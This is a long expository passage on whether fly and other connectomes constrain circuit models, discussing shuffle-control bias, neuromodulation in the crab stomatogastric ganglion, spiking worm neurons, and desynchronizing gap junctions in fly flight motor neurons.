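To argue that wiring matters, modelers often shuffle it and show that the model gets worse. Shiu and colleagues did this for the feeding response, and Minnick and colleagues did it for the search for odors. Liu objects that the cell settings were chosen to make the real wiring work and then reused for the shuffled wiring.

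The result is a bias even when wiring makes no difference at all. Suppose that two wirings are equally good on average, that their scores vary across settings with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the two sets of scores have a correlation of $\rho$. A modeler tries many settings and keeps the fraction $p$ at which the first wiring scores best. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first wiring will then appear better by

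$$\text{bias} = \sigma (1 - \rho)\, \frac{\phi(\alpha)}{p}$$

where $\alpha$ is the cutoff in standard deviations and $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve there. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, keeping the best half of the settings creates an advantage of 0.04. Keeping only the best tenth creates one of 0.09. Liu also measured the bias directly by comparing two shuffled wirings and calling one of them "real". The one with the label came out ahead for all six kinds of shuffling, by about 0.016 in models of the mushroom body and by up to 0.18 in models of the compass.

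Liu therefore compared real and shuffled wiring under three protocols. The first, which is the usual practice, gives both wirings settings at which the real one works. The second tunes each wiring separately and compares their best results. The third and strictest also tunes them separately, but allows only settings consistent with independent measurements from flies, so it can be used only where such measurements exist.

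The table shows how much better the real wiring scored than the shuffled one. The mushroom-body scores measure how accurately the model remembers odors, where guessing gives 0.5. The compass scores measure how well the model holds a direction in the dark, where 1 is perfect memory.

| What the shuffling disrupts | Settings that suit the real wiring | Each wiring tuned separately | Tuned separately within measured limits |
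|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of reward and punishment dopamine | +0.22 | +0.40 | +0.22 |
| Kenyon-cell outputs, across subtypes | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.09 |
| Kenyon-cell outputs, within a subtype | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| Compass wiring, whole circuit | +0.72 | +0.61 | No measurements available |

### Odors and dopamine in the mushroom body

Liu's mushroom-body model learns 60 odors one after another, each paired at random with reward or punishment. Liu ran it with 200 combinations of seven unknown settings, including learning speed and the number of Kenyon cells that respond to an odor. In a fly, one family of dopamine neurons responds to reward and another to punishment, and the two reach largely different output neurons. When Liu mixed the two families' connections, the model remembered fewer odors under all three protocols, and the mixed version never did better at any of the 200 combinations.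 This part of the wiring seems to matter whatever the settings are.

For the outputs of the Kenyon cells, however, the result depends almost entirely on what share of the active cells belong to α′β′, one of the three main subtypes. α′β′ cells make up 17.7% of all Kenyon cells. The real wiring does better than the shuffled wiring when their share of the active cells is well below that, and worse when it is well above. The share hardly affects the shuffled versions, because shuffling spreads each subtype's outputs evenly.

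In earlier recordings, α′β′ cells were the most excitable subtype, so their share of the active cells should be more than 17.7%. But the model with real wiring learns poorly in that range, reaching Liu's standard at only 26 of 105 combinations. A modeler who adjusts the settings until the model learns will therefore tend to choose a low share, where the real wiring looks good. When Liu excluded shares below 17.7%, the real wiring's advantage of 0.09 became a disadvantage of 0.09. A second run, with new settings and shuffles and predictions written down beforehand, gave the same reversal.

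More recent imaging gives an actual figure. On average an odor activates about 30% of α′β′ cells, 10% of αβ cells and 7% of γ cells. With the number of each in the connectome, the α′β′ share of the active cells is

$$\frac{0.30 \times 917}{0.30 \times 917 + 0.10 \times 1771 + 0.07 \times 2489} \approx 0.44$$

At shares near this value, the model with real wiring learned at only one of 120 combinations, and its memory was close to chance. The shuffled versions learned at about 30% of them. Flies learn odors with this wiring, so Liu reasonably concludes that the model lacks something the fly has. One candidate is feedback from the inhibitory APL neuron.

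Liu also tried a version in which all subtypes were equally excitable. Only 2 to 8% of its active cells were α′β′, and the real wiring scored 0.19 higher than the shuffled wiring. So a modeler who gives every Kenyon cell the same settings, as the whole-brain models do, may find that the real wiring is better for a reason that doesn't hold in the fly.

### The compass and the rotated eye

The wiring of the fly's compass holds up much better. Liu simulated 155 of its neurons at 400 combinations of settings, gave them a direction and then turned off the input. The real circuit kept a single bump of activity in place at 42% of the combinations, while circuits with random partners, in which each neuron kept its number of connections, did so at none. Where the real circuit worked, it always had a better memory than these random ones. At those settings, its bump also followed the simulated fly's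 turns in 71% of runs, and in 86% of those runs it moved in the direction the anatomy implies. Circuits with more limited shuffling followed the turns in 35% of runs or fewer, and in those runs the bump moved in the implied direction about half the time.

The real wiring makes a compass easy to obtain, but it still failed to hold a bump at 58% of the combinations. Success depended mainly on the balance between excitation and inhibition, which the connectome doesn't show. Liu also cites work in which shuffled compass wiring could hold a heading, although not as a bump on a ring, after training had adjusted every neuron separately.

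The remaining circuit is the motion model of Lappalainen and colleagues. Liu's result for this circuit is mainly about the test itself. Liu rotated all of the circuit's connections by 180 degrees. The rotated circuit can do the task almost as well as the original, with an error only about 0.07 higher, if the decoder learns to read it the other way round. But with the original settings and decoder, its error rose by 32% in the ten best models. Scrambling the positions of each cell's inputs does real damage, yet it raised the error by only 7%. The rotated circuit had a higher error than the scrambled one in all 50 models, and 20,000 further training steps did not reverse this ranking in any of the five models Liu retrained.

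A low score for shuffled wiring may thus mean only that nobody has tuned the settings for it. The gaps that Shiu's and Minnick's teams found are large, and Minnick's team used settings from a different map, so tuning probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But neither team tuned the shuffled network separately, so their evidence that the wiring matters is weaker than it first appears.

### Recording some neurons to predict the rest

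Recordings of neural activity can supply some of what the wiring diagram lacks. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) asked how many neurons an experimenter would have to record. They simulated pairs of networks. In each pair, a "teacher" network stood for a real brain, and a "student" network had the same connections but not the teacher's single-neuron settings, such as how strongly each cell responds to its input. They adjusted the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the others. Two of the teachers used real connectomes, one of a movement circuit in the fly larva and one of the adult fly's compass.

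Recording a small number of neurons was enough to predict the others well above chance. The number needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe the neurons' combined activity. A compass has low dimensionality because its state is little more than the position of one bump. Without the connectome, the same procedure failed to predict the unrecorded neurons. This is a good argument for making connectomes, but it also means that they need to be combined with recordings from the animal. And because the teachers were simulations, the student always had the right equations, whereas a modeler working from a real fly does not know whether the equations are right.

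Recordings from real flies suggest that the usual equation is often wrong. In *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, Currier and Clandinin (2025) recorded the visual responses of about 500 neurons from 43 cell types and compared them with predictions from the connectome. The predictions were good for orientation, such as whether a cell prefers vertical or horizontal edges. That is encouraging for Seung (2024), who used wiring alone in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* to argue that six cell types detect the orientation of edges. The predictions were poor for the size of a cell's receptive field, the part of the visual scene to which it responds. How much of the visual map a neuron's branches covered did not reliably predict how large an area it responded to.

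*Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics*, an earlier conference summary by Currier (2025), reports that direction and color preferences were also predictable from the connectome. But summing the activity of a cell's inputs, each weighted by the strength of its connection, described the cell's response poorly. Nearly all the models so far compute essentially this sum. A few strong inputs, which tend to respond alike, had more influence than their share of the synapses would suggest. Lappalainen and colleagues' models could partly account for this, since training can make some types of connection stronger per synapse. The Shiu model cannot, because all its synapses have the same strength.

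Currier also reports that cell types with similar wiring did not reliably have similar responses, although types with similar responses tended to have similar wiring. The preprint of the final paper repeats the second half, but the published abstract leaves it out, so the claim deserves some caution. If it holds, a modeler can't safely guess what an unrecorded cell does from a recorded cell with similar connections.

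### Circuits that wiring does and does not pin down

Sparse wiring makes it easier to predict neurons' activity from their connections. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits, treating each network as an unknown brain. They copied its connections into a new network and trained the copy on the same task. When they copied only which connections existed, not their strengths, the activity of matching neurons had a median correlation of 0.85 in networks with 10% of the possible connections, but only 0.38 in networks with 80%. Adding a rough estimate of each connection's strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. The fly's brain is far sparser than any of these networks, but signals in the networks flow in only one direction, while brains are full of loops like the self-exciting neuron's.

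A simple rhythm can also survive a wide range of settings. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, examined a published 148-neuron circuit, cut down from a larger simulation of walking. The circuit kept its rhythm at all 32 new random draws of the settings, but removing any one of its three interneurons, the cells between its inputs and its motor neurons, destroyed the rhythm. They counted only draws at which the full simulation also walked, so the result is better evidence of which neurons the rhythm needs than of how often the wiring produces one. The smaller circuit also reportedly lost the ability to speed up or slow down its rhythm with the strength of the stimulus.

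Wiring thus constrains a circuit best when the connections are sparse, the activity follows a few patterns and biologists already know what the circuit is for. The compass and the motion detectors meet all three conditions. Wiring constrains quantities much less, such as how many Kenyon cells respond to an odor, how long activity lasts, or how large an area a visual cell covers. It also leaves open some choices between opposites, as with T4c, unless somebody records from a cell.

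A circuit for fear or pleasure would lack most of these advantages. Lappalainen and colleagues could train their models because the correct motion is known at every point of the film, but nobody has a comparable measure of how bad something feels. A modeler could instead train a simulated fly to flee from a shadow, but more than one combination of settings would probably produce that behavior. The settings would also stay fixed after training, as the 734 numbers in the motion models do. In a living fly, neuromodulators keep changing them, and a lasting state such as fear may consist partly of those changes.

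## The crab's stomach circuit and the properties of single neurons

The best evidence of how much such changes can alter a fixed circuit comes from the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters. This cluster of about 30 neurons controls the muscles of the foregut, where the animal chews and filters its food. Biologists have known its wiring for decades, and it keeps producing its rhythms for days in a dish, so they can test cell by cell how much of its activity the wiring explains.

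The ganglion produces two rhythms. The gastric mill rhythm drives the teeth that chew food, about once every ten seconds. The pyloric rhythm drives the filtering of food further back, about once a second in crabs. In lobsters, 14 neurons of six types produce the pyloric rhythm. Gap junctions join the anterior burster (AB) neuron and two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons, so the three set the pace together. The lateral pyloric (LP) neuron fires next, followed by a group of pyloric (PY) neurons. The other two types, VD and IC, have one cell each.

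The chemical synapses among these cells are all inhibitory. With the settings of Shiu and colleagues' fly model, the cells would never fire without outside input, because all of them would start silent and none could excite another. Harris-Warrick (1989) recalls in *Mechanisms for Neuromodulation of Biological Neural Networks* that early models built from simple threshold neurons gave some insight into the order of firing but could not explain the rhythm. Modelers also needed to know how each neuron's own ion channels shape its behavior.

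### How channels make a neuron burst or rebound

Each type of ion channel lets particular charged particles through the membrane and opens under its own conditions. A standard model of a neuron with several types looks like this:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -\sum_k g_k\, o_k\,(V - E_k) - \sum_j g_j\, s_j\,(V - E_j)$$

The first sum covers the neuron's own channels. For channel type $k$, $g_k$ is the channels' total capacity to carry current, and $o_k$ is the fraction open, which usually depends on the voltage. $E_k$ is the voltage towards which the current pulls the cell, high for sodium and calcium and low for potassium. The second sum does the same for the synapses, where $s_j$ rises when the sending neuron is active. $C$ is the membrane's capacity to store charge. In a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the first sum contains only a single leak with constant conductance.

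With more types of channel, a neuron can burst without any input. Calcium channels let positive charge in and raise the voltage, and sodium channels produce a run of fast spikes on top. Meanwhile, calcium builds up inside the cell and opens certain potassium channels, which let positive charge out and end the burst. The low voltage then opens H channels, which slowly let positive charge back in until the calcium channels open again.

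Inhibition can also make such a neuron fire. While the inhibition holds the voltage down, H channels open, and inactivated sodium and calcium channels become able to open again. When the inhibition stops, the voltage overshoots its old level and the cell fires a rebound burst. The followers, LP and PY, both fire this way after the pacemaker inhibits them, with LP firing first because it rebounds sooner.

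In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder gave several model neurons strong inhibitory bursts from the same model pacemaker. The table compares three of these neurons with a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron at rest.

| Model neuron | Before the inhibition | After the inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| LP, version 2 | Fires steadily | Fires a burst that ends by itself |
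| LP, version 5 | Fires steadily | Fires until the next inhibition |
| PY, version 3 | Silent | Fires indefinitely |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | Silent | Silent |

The two LP versions have the same amounts of six of their eight currents. Version 5 has somewhat less H current and none of the potassium current that calcium switches on, which is probably why its burst doesn't end.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

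Prinz and colleagues wanted to know how precisely an animal has to set its channels and synapses to get a working rhythm. They simplified the pyloric circuit to three model neurons by merging AB and PD into one pacemaker cell, merging all the PY cells into another, keeping LP, and leaving out VD and IC. Seven inhibitory synapses connected the three. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens. An active synapse at the top of this range almost completely controls the receiving cell's voltage. The 135,000 combinations of synapse strengths and 150 combinations of cells made 20,250,000 circuits, which took several months to simulate and sort.

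In 4,047,375 of the circuits, or 20%, the three neurons fired in the right order, with a pause after the pacemaker's burst. The team then applied a stricter test, which required 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, to fall within the ranges recorded in 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

These successful circuits had very little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the circuits, and it is weak in real lobsters too. Even within groups of circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10% on every feature, most synapses varied over the whole range.

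Changing only the neurons could disrupt the rhythm. Prinz and colleagues show five circuits with identical synapse strengths but different versions of the neurons. One produces a nearly normal rhythm. In another, LP fires steadily while the other two cells are silent. Of the remaining three, one has irregular bursts, one has PY skipping every second cycle, and one has PY firing before LP. A modeler who measured every synapse in this circuit exactly would still not know which of these five circuits the animal has.

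Real animals also seem to vary. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the density of a given channel in the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues drew on their own recordings and models to question the conclusion that animals build their circuits with such different values. The simulations show that widely different settings can produce the rhythm, but not how many of those settings occur in living lobsters.

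### Several rhythms from the same ganglion

The properties of the neurons in a crab's stomach ganglion change within a day. More than 30 substances modulate the ganglion, according to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, and in the living animal its rhythm varies with feeding.

In experiments Harris-Warrick describes, blocking the nerve that brings modulators from other ganglia usually stops the pyloric rhythm, and the cells either fall silent or fire steadily. Adding dopamine, serotonin or octopamine to the dish can restart the rhythm, but each produces its own speed and timing, sometimes with different cells taking part.

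To find out why, Harris-Warrick's group isolated single neurons by killing the other cells or blocking the synapses. The isolated AB neuron showed no rhythm until dopamine made it burst regularly. Dopamine silenced two other cell types and made the rest fire steadily. So even in a circuit of 14 cells, dopamine's effect on one neuron doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

Modulators can reverse the sign of a connection. PD weakly inhibits IC through a chemical synapse and also has a weak electrical connection to it, which moves IC's voltage in the same direction as PD's. Dopamine weakens the chemical synapse, so the electrical connection has the larger effect and activity in PD raises IC's voltage. Octopamine strengthens the chemical synapse, so the same activity lowers IC's voltage. A connectome-only model that assigns this connection a single plus or minus sign would be wrong under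 one of the two chemicals.

Pouring a chemical over a whole ganglion only crudely imitates what an animal does, as Harris-Warrick acknowledges. Experiments in which the animal's own cells release the chemicals address part of this objection. One set of sensory cells in the stomach releases serotonin and acetylcholine when a muscle stretches. A brief pulse of current into a gastric mill neuron called DG is normally too weak to make it spike, but after experimenters stimulated one of these sensory cells, the same pulse set off a prolonged burst.

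Modulators can also add a second rhythm to a neuron's activity. Fahoum and Blitz (2021), in *Neuronal Switching between Single- and Dual-Network Activity via Modulation of Intrinsic Membrane Properties*, studied LPG, a type of neuron in the crab *Cancer borealis* that normally bursts only with the pyloric rhythm. When they stimulated MCN5, a neuron that projects into the ganglion from outside, LPG kept its fast bursts but added long, slow ones in time with chewing. The slow rhythm's share of LPG's activity rose from 0.3% to 31%.

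MCN5 releases a peptide called Gly¹-SIFamide, which is related to the fly's SIFamide. Applied alone, the peptide raised the share to only about 10%. Fahoum and Blitz traced the difference to LP, which inhibits LPG. The peptide excites LP, but MCN5 also releases glutamate, which inhibits LP. When they silenced LP, the peptide raised the share to 28%.

They then removed LPG's known inputs from both circuits. The fast bursts stopped, since they depend on current from the pacemaker through electrical synapses, but the slow bursts continued. The peptide had changed LPG itself, without any change in the wiring diagram. Snyder and Blitz (2022) found in *Multiple Intrinsic Membrane Properties are Modulated in a Switch from Single- to Dual-Network Activity* that the peptide made the neuron more excitable, strengthened its rebound from inhibition and made its firing slow down less during a long stimulus.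 The slow bursts seem to depend mainly on H channels, a persistent sodium current, and one or more currents related to calcium.

### Whether a modeler needs the exact values

The wiring of this ganglion thus supports several behaviors, which is a problem for connectome-only models. But one behavior can also arise from many settings, which could help modelers, since they may not need the exact values if the animal doesn't. Prinz and colleagues suggest that a circuit may not need every value tuned precisely, as long as the values balance one another. A simulated fly with the wrong channel densities might then still work like a fly, just as lobsters work alike despite their differences.

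This reply has some force, but guessing the values is still risky. Only about one circuit in 45 passed the strict test, and that figure overstates a guessing modeler's chances, because the team had selected its 16 neurons from a collection of almost 1.7 million for already behaving like the real cells. The pacemakers burst without input, and the followers rebounded at about the right time. Many combinations of values work, but they are a small fraction of the possible ones.

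The tolerance may also come from the channels that simple models omit. *Cellular switches orchestrate rhythmic circuits* (Drion, Franci and Sepulchre, 2018) models a small network that controls both of the stomach's rhythms. The network was robust and easy to reconfigure when each cell had an internal mechanism for switching how it fires. Without that mechanism, the rhythms were fragile and depended entirely on particular synapse strengths. A modeler who uses simpler neurons may therefore need to know the synapses more exactly.

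In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) compared the two kinds of error. They built 100 versions of the three-neuron circuit with similar rhythms but very different values. In each version they randomly changed either the 27 values for the cells' own channels or the seven for the synapses, by up to 100%. In all 100 versions, changes to the channels disrupted the rhythm more. Synapse counts give a modeler at least some idea of the synapse strengths, but the connectome has no such count for the channels, whose values matter more in this circuit.

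The result may not hold for a whole fly brain. Strengthening an inhibitory synapse has less effect as the receiving cell nears its lowest voltage, which makes an all-inhibitory circuit unusually tolerant of changes in its synapses. Fournier and colleagues accept that synapses may matter more in circuits where excitation dominates, and most of the fly's neurons are probably excitatory.

Two circuits can also match under one condition and differ under another. Fournier and colleagues' 100 versions had similar rhythms but differed in how well they withstood the same changes. Prinz and colleagues note that many of their successful circuits might fail if they also had to work under various modulators. In crabs, modulators may help keep individuals alike. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* reports that medium concentrations of modulators applied together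 made the pyloric rhythms of different animals more similar. A model tuned to match a fly's behavior in one state could therefore respond wrongly if somebody added the chemistry of hunger or danger.

### Neurons in worms and flies

*C. elegans AWA Olfactory Neurons Fire Calcium-Mediated All-or-None Action Potentials* (2018) showed that a smell neuron in the worm, called AWA, fires spikes. One type of calcium channel starts the spike, and a potassium channel ends it. The worm has no genes for the voltage-gated sodium channels that produce spikes in most animals, and biologists had thought that its neurons used only graded voltages, so simple model neurons seemed adequate for it.

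AVL and DVB, two motor neurons that make the worm empty its gut about every 45 seconds, also spike. Jiang, Su and colleagues (2022), in *C. elegans enteric motor neurons fire synchronized action potentials underlying the defecation motor program*, found that each spike lasts almost 400 milliseconds. In AVL, a potassium channel that opens as the voltage falls then produces a second, downward spike. RIS, a nearby neuron that uses the same transmitter as AVL, and DVC, which lies right next to DVB, did not spike at any current the team tried. A modeler who used position or transmitter to guess how these cells behave would have been misled.

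The spikes seem to affect the worm's behavior. In worms with mutations in two calcium channel genes, AVL never fired a complete action potential and the regular expulsions stopped, although the mutations presumably affected other cells too.

Other worm neurons have more subtle properties. Shindou (2019) mentions RMD neurons, which respond to injected current in an all-or-none way, and a taste neuron whose response is out of proportion to the current. *Reliability of an interneuron response depends on an integrated sensory state* reports that the AIA neuron responds reliably only when several sensory neurons are active together. This is probably because AIA's own currents tend to hold its voltage at one of two levels, and a weak input usually fails to move it from the lower level to the higher one.

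Fly neurons also differ from one another, as the motion models showed. They also adjust their ion channels in response to their own electrical activity, according to work that Prinz and colleagues cite, so a cell's properties depend partly on its history.

A whole-brain model with identical leaky integrate-and-fire neurons leaves out all of these differences. None of its neurons can start a rhythm alone, fire because inhibition has ended, or keep firing after a brief input without further excitation from other cells. Dopamine cannot change a cell's own firing properties either. In the Shiu model it acts like any other excitatory transmitter, but in the lobster it can turn a cell with no rhythm of its own into a pacemaker.

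Some of what the model loses may bear on affect. The study of AIA suggests that it represents positive valence, roughly a signal that several senses all indicate good conditions. Someone arguing for affect in worms might well cite such a signal, though it doesn't show that a worm feels anything. A modeler could not tell from the wiring diagram that AIA's voltage tends to settle at one of two levels.

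## The fly's flight circuit and its electrical synapses

Gap junctions keep the motor neurons that power a fly's flight from firing together. The adult fly maps don't show these junctions, so a model built only from the maps lacks this mechanism. Electrical synapses are best known for the opposite effect, synchronizing cells, and much of the early research concentrated on it. In the lobster's stomach ganglion, for example, gap junctions help the AB and PD neurons burst together.

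### How current crosses a gap junction

Each of the two cells contributes half of a gap junction channel, and the halves dock to form a pore. The current that flows from cell $j$ into cell $i$ is

$$I_{ij} = g_{\text{gap}}\,(V_j - V_i)$$

where $g_{\text{gap}}$ is the conductance of the junction. Current runs from the higher voltage to the lower one, usually in either direction. It needs no transmitter, so there is practically no delay, and it needs no spike, because any difference in voltage will drive it.

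Suppose that cells A and B both rest at −60 mV, the junction has a conductance of 0.2 nanosiemens, and an electrode raises A to −50 mV and holds it there. At first, 0.2 × 10 = 2 picoamperes flow into B. As B's voltage rises, charge leaks out through B's own membrane. If the leak conductance $g_L$ is 8.6 nanosiemens, the two currents balance when B has risen by

$$10 \text{ mV} \times \frac{g_{\text{gap}}}{g_{\text{gap}} + g_L} = 10 \text{ mV} \times \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 8.6} \approx 0.23 \text{ mV}$$

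The fraction, here about 0.023, is the coupling coefficient. If the electrode holds A at −70 mV instead, B falls by 0.23 mV. A synapse in the Shiu model cannot behave like this because its sign is fixed and it has no effect until the sending neuron spikes.

A membrane takes time to charge, so slow changes in voltage cross a junction better than fast ones. A longer dip in voltage often follows a spike, and *On the Diverse Functions of Electrical Synapses* (2022) describes cases in which the dip crosses so much better than the spike that the junction works like an inhibitory synapse. Some junctions also conduct mainly one way. The giant fiber, a large neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump, makes one form of the channel protein, and its target cells make another. *Molecular Mechanism of Rectification at Identified Electrical Synapses* found that a channel built from both forms conducts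 well only when the giant fiber's side is more positive.

### Why the fly maps miss them

Under an electron microscope, a gap junction is a flat patch where two membranes come within about two nanometers of each other, according to *A Pipeline for Volume Electron Microscopy of the Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System*. That is a quarter of the width of a pixel in the male fly images. Even at finer resolution, a conventional image shows the junction clearly only if the slice cuts straight across it. For a junction at an angle, the microscopist has to photograph the same slice at several tilts, which is impractical for a large volume of tissue, as *Extracellular space preservation aids the connectomic analysis of neural circuits* points out. The slow method used to preserve tissue for the first worm map distorted the cells and pulled weak contacts apart, which happened to make the gap junctions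 easier to recognize, though some remain ambiguous.

Biologists therefore look for electrical synapses in other ways. Invertebrates build the channels from proteins called innexins, and the fly has eight innexin genes. A fluorescent antibody that sticks to one of these proteins shows where junctions may be, though it can also stick to half-channels that have no partner. Biologists can also inject a small dye molecule into one neuron and see which neighbors it reaches. The most informative method is paired recording, in which an experimenter injects current into one neuron and measures the voltage in another. This gives the coupling coefficient directly, but only for one pair at a time.

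Georg Ammer and two colleagues surveyed the fly's brain with antibodies and found electrical synapses in almost every area, though not in every neuron, according to the Max Planck Society's *The dark matter of the brain*. When they switched off these synapses in part of the visual system, the affected neurons responded much more weakly to some stimuli, and certain types began to oscillate on their own. Aldworth and Stopfer (2022), in *Insect neuroscience*, describe the synapses' steadying effect as a surprising new function for gap junctions.

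### Five neurons that take turns

A fruit fly beats its wings about 200 times a second, much faster than its flight motor neurons fire. The muscles that power the wings contract when stretched, so the downstroke and upstroke muscles keep triggering each other. The motor neurons only have to keep enough calcium in the muscles for this to continue. On each side of the body, five motor neurons, MN1 to MN5, serve the six fibers of the downstroke muscle.

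In *Gap junctions desynchronize a neural circuit to stabilize insect flight* (2023), Hürkey, Niemeyer and colleagues recorded from these neurons while tethered flies beat their wings. Each neuron fired between about 3 and 12 times a second, or once every 20 to 40 wingbeats. All five fired at the same rate, with their spikes spread roughly evenly through each firing cycle. If each neuron fires five times a second, one of the five fires about every 40 milliseconds. Each fly switched between several firing orders, and the same orders were more common across different flies.

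The neurons seem to produce this pattern among themselves. When the team used light to activate all five at once, they fired faster but still took turns, so they don't need patterned input. They also took turns after the team reduced their receptors for inhibitory transmitters. The team found no sign that these neurons make chemical synapses onto any cell in the nerve cord.

Paired recordings showed electrical coupling between the motor neurons. The coupling coefficient was about 0.023 between MN1 and MN2 and between MN3 and MN4, and about 0.01 between the other pairs tested. Both values are low compared with most electrical synapses.

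The team then changed the amount of ShakB, the innexin in these junctions. The table shows the effect on MN4 and MN5. A synchronization index of 1 means two neurons always fire together. Neurons that fire independently score about 0.64 on average, by the index's definition.

| Junctions between the motor neurons | Timing of MN4 and MN5 | Median synchronization index |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Rarely fire close together | 0.56 |
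| Reduced until undetectable | Close to random, with a slight tendency to fire together | 0.61 |
| Strengthened | Often fire together | 0.84 |

The difference between the first two rows is small, and the groups had only 11 and nine flies. But the timing of individual spikes shows the change more clearly than the index does. In normal flies, MN5 hardly ever fired just before or after MN4, and this gap disappeared when the team removed the junctions. Recordings of all five neurons confirmed that they no longer took turns properly.

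The firing pattern matters because calcium in a muscle fiber rises within about 6 milliseconds of a spike, then fades with a time constant of about 80 milliseconds. If the neurons take turns, one fiber's calcium rises while another's falls, and the total stays fairly steady. In flies with strengthened junctions, the neurons fired together and wingbeat frequency fluctuated about eight times as much. These fluctuations were nearly as large as the changes a fly makes when its surroundings appear to move, so they would probably interfere with its control of altitude. In flies without junctions, the neurons fired almost at random, so wingbeat frequency probably fluctuated less than in flies with strengthened junctions.

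### How a weak connection pushes spikes apart

Current through a gap junction always reduces the voltage difference between two cells, so strong junctions bring their spikes together. In Hürkey and colleagues' simulation of the five neurons, coupling coefficients above 0.21 made all of them fire at once, while coefficients below 0.05 made them take turns.

With a weak junction, a spike in one neuron only nudges the other. The nudge brings the other neuron's next spike forward by an amount that depends on where that neuron is in its own cycle. Let $\phi$ be the fraction of the cycle that has passed since the neuron last fired, and $Z(\phi)$ the amount by which a nudge advances its next spike. If neuron A fires a fraction $\psi$ of a cycle ahead of an identical neuron B, a simplified version of the team's model gives A's lead one cycle later:

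$$\psi_{\text{next}} = \psi + Z(\psi) - Z(1 - \psi)$$

B fires when A is early in its cycle, at $\psi$, and A fires when B is late in its cycle, at $1 - \psi$. Suppose a nudge has more effect early in the cycle, using the invented formula $Z(\phi) = 0.1\,(1 - \phi)$. If A leads by 0.1 of a cycle, B's spike advances A by 0.09, but A's spike advances B by only 0.01. A's lead grows to 0.18 and keeps growing until the two neurons are half a cycle apart, where the nudges are equal. If nudges had more effect late in the cycle, with $Z(\phi) = 0.1\,\phi$, the lead would shrink from 0.1 to 0.02 and the neurons would soon fire together. Five neurons can't all be half a cycle apart, so they spread out evenly.

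The shape of $Z$ depends on the neuron's ion channels, and in these neurons especially on a potassium channel called Shab. Simulated neurons with the same weak junctions had a synchronization index of 0.26 with a low amount of Shab and 0.99 with more. Nearly doubling the Shab current in living flies raised the index for MN3 and MN4 from 0.43 to 0.52. This change was in the direction the model predicted but much smaller than in the simulation, perhaps because the amount of extra Shab varied between flies. The dip in voltage after each spike may also help keep the neurons from firing together, since it crossed the junctions about four times as well as the spike did. However, the simulated neurons still fired in turn without a pronounced dip.

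Modelers had predicted for decades that weak electrical synapses could keep neurons firing out of step, but *On the Diverse Functions of Electrical Synapses* found little experimental evidence for it. One of the few examples, a brief effect in cerebellar neurons in a dish, did not appear in a later study of living animals. The fly's flight neurons are therefore an important case.

### What a chemical map would have predicted

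Hürkey and colleagues' evidence suggests that a map of chemical synapses would show five motor neurons that share excitatory input but have no connections with one another. A modeler would expect them to fire independently, or slightly together because of the shared input. The neurons do fire this way in flies that lack the electrical synapses. A modeler who knew from recordings that the neurons normally take turns might look for inhibitory synapses, which earlier researchers had proposed as the explanation.

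A list of which cells have junctions would not be enough either. When the junctions between all five simulated neurons were equally strong, the neurons fired one after another, but no firing order was more common than the others. Adding the measured difference in strength between pairs made the most common orders match those in real flies.

Electrical synapses can also complicate circuits that do have chemical connections. Marder (2015), in *Understanding Brains*, recalls working out the connections between the lobster's AB, PD and LP neurons with Judith Eisen in the early 1980s. Nine different circuits fitted their recordings, and they found the right one by using light to kill neurons singly or in pairs. LP appeared to inhibit AB, but it did so only indirectly, through AB's electrical coupling to PD. A map of only the chemical synapses would omit that coupling. Marder warned modelers of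 the fly about this kind of parallel pathway.

According to *Shaking B Mediates Synaptic Coupling*, the fly's giant fiber makes both electrical and chemical synapses onto the motor neuron for the jump muscle and onto PSI, a neuron that relays its signal to the flight muscles. A model that includes only the chemical synapses can have the right connections but get their speed and strength wrong.

### A few junctions added by hand

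Most whole-brain fly models leave out electrical synapses. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, added some by hand to simulations of a female and a male connectome, each with about 160,000 neurons and the Shiu model's equations. In some experiments, each giant fiber spike raised the voltage of the jump motor neuron and PSI by 10.5 mV a tenth of a millisecond later. One spike was enough to make them fire, since a resting neuron in this model needs a rise of only 7 mV. Both cells fired 0.2 milliseconds after every giant fiber spike, compared with about 0.3 in flies. The model's chemical synapses could not have produced such a fast response because they have a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. In flight experiments, a similar link ran from the halteres, the fly's balance organs, to a steering motor neuron.

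These links only partly imitate gap junctions. They deliver a fixed jolt after a spike, whereas the current through a real junction depends on the voltage difference between the two neurons and can lower a neuron's voltage as well as raise it. A one-way link is a reasonable approximation for the giant fiber, whose junctions conduct mainly one way, but it would not reproduce the weak, two-way coupling among MN1–MN5. Muñoz Arias added no junctions between those neurons.

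The self-sustaining loop that Minnick and colleagues had to weaken also caused trouble in Muñoz Arias's work on smell. Muñoz Arias deleted the connections behind it (36,261 connections with 354,359 synapses in the female network) and corrected the sign of the APL neuron. Without these two changes, an odor set off self-sustaining activity in about 7,900 neurons. Weakening or deleting the loop stops the runaway activity, but neither adds the missing gap junctions.

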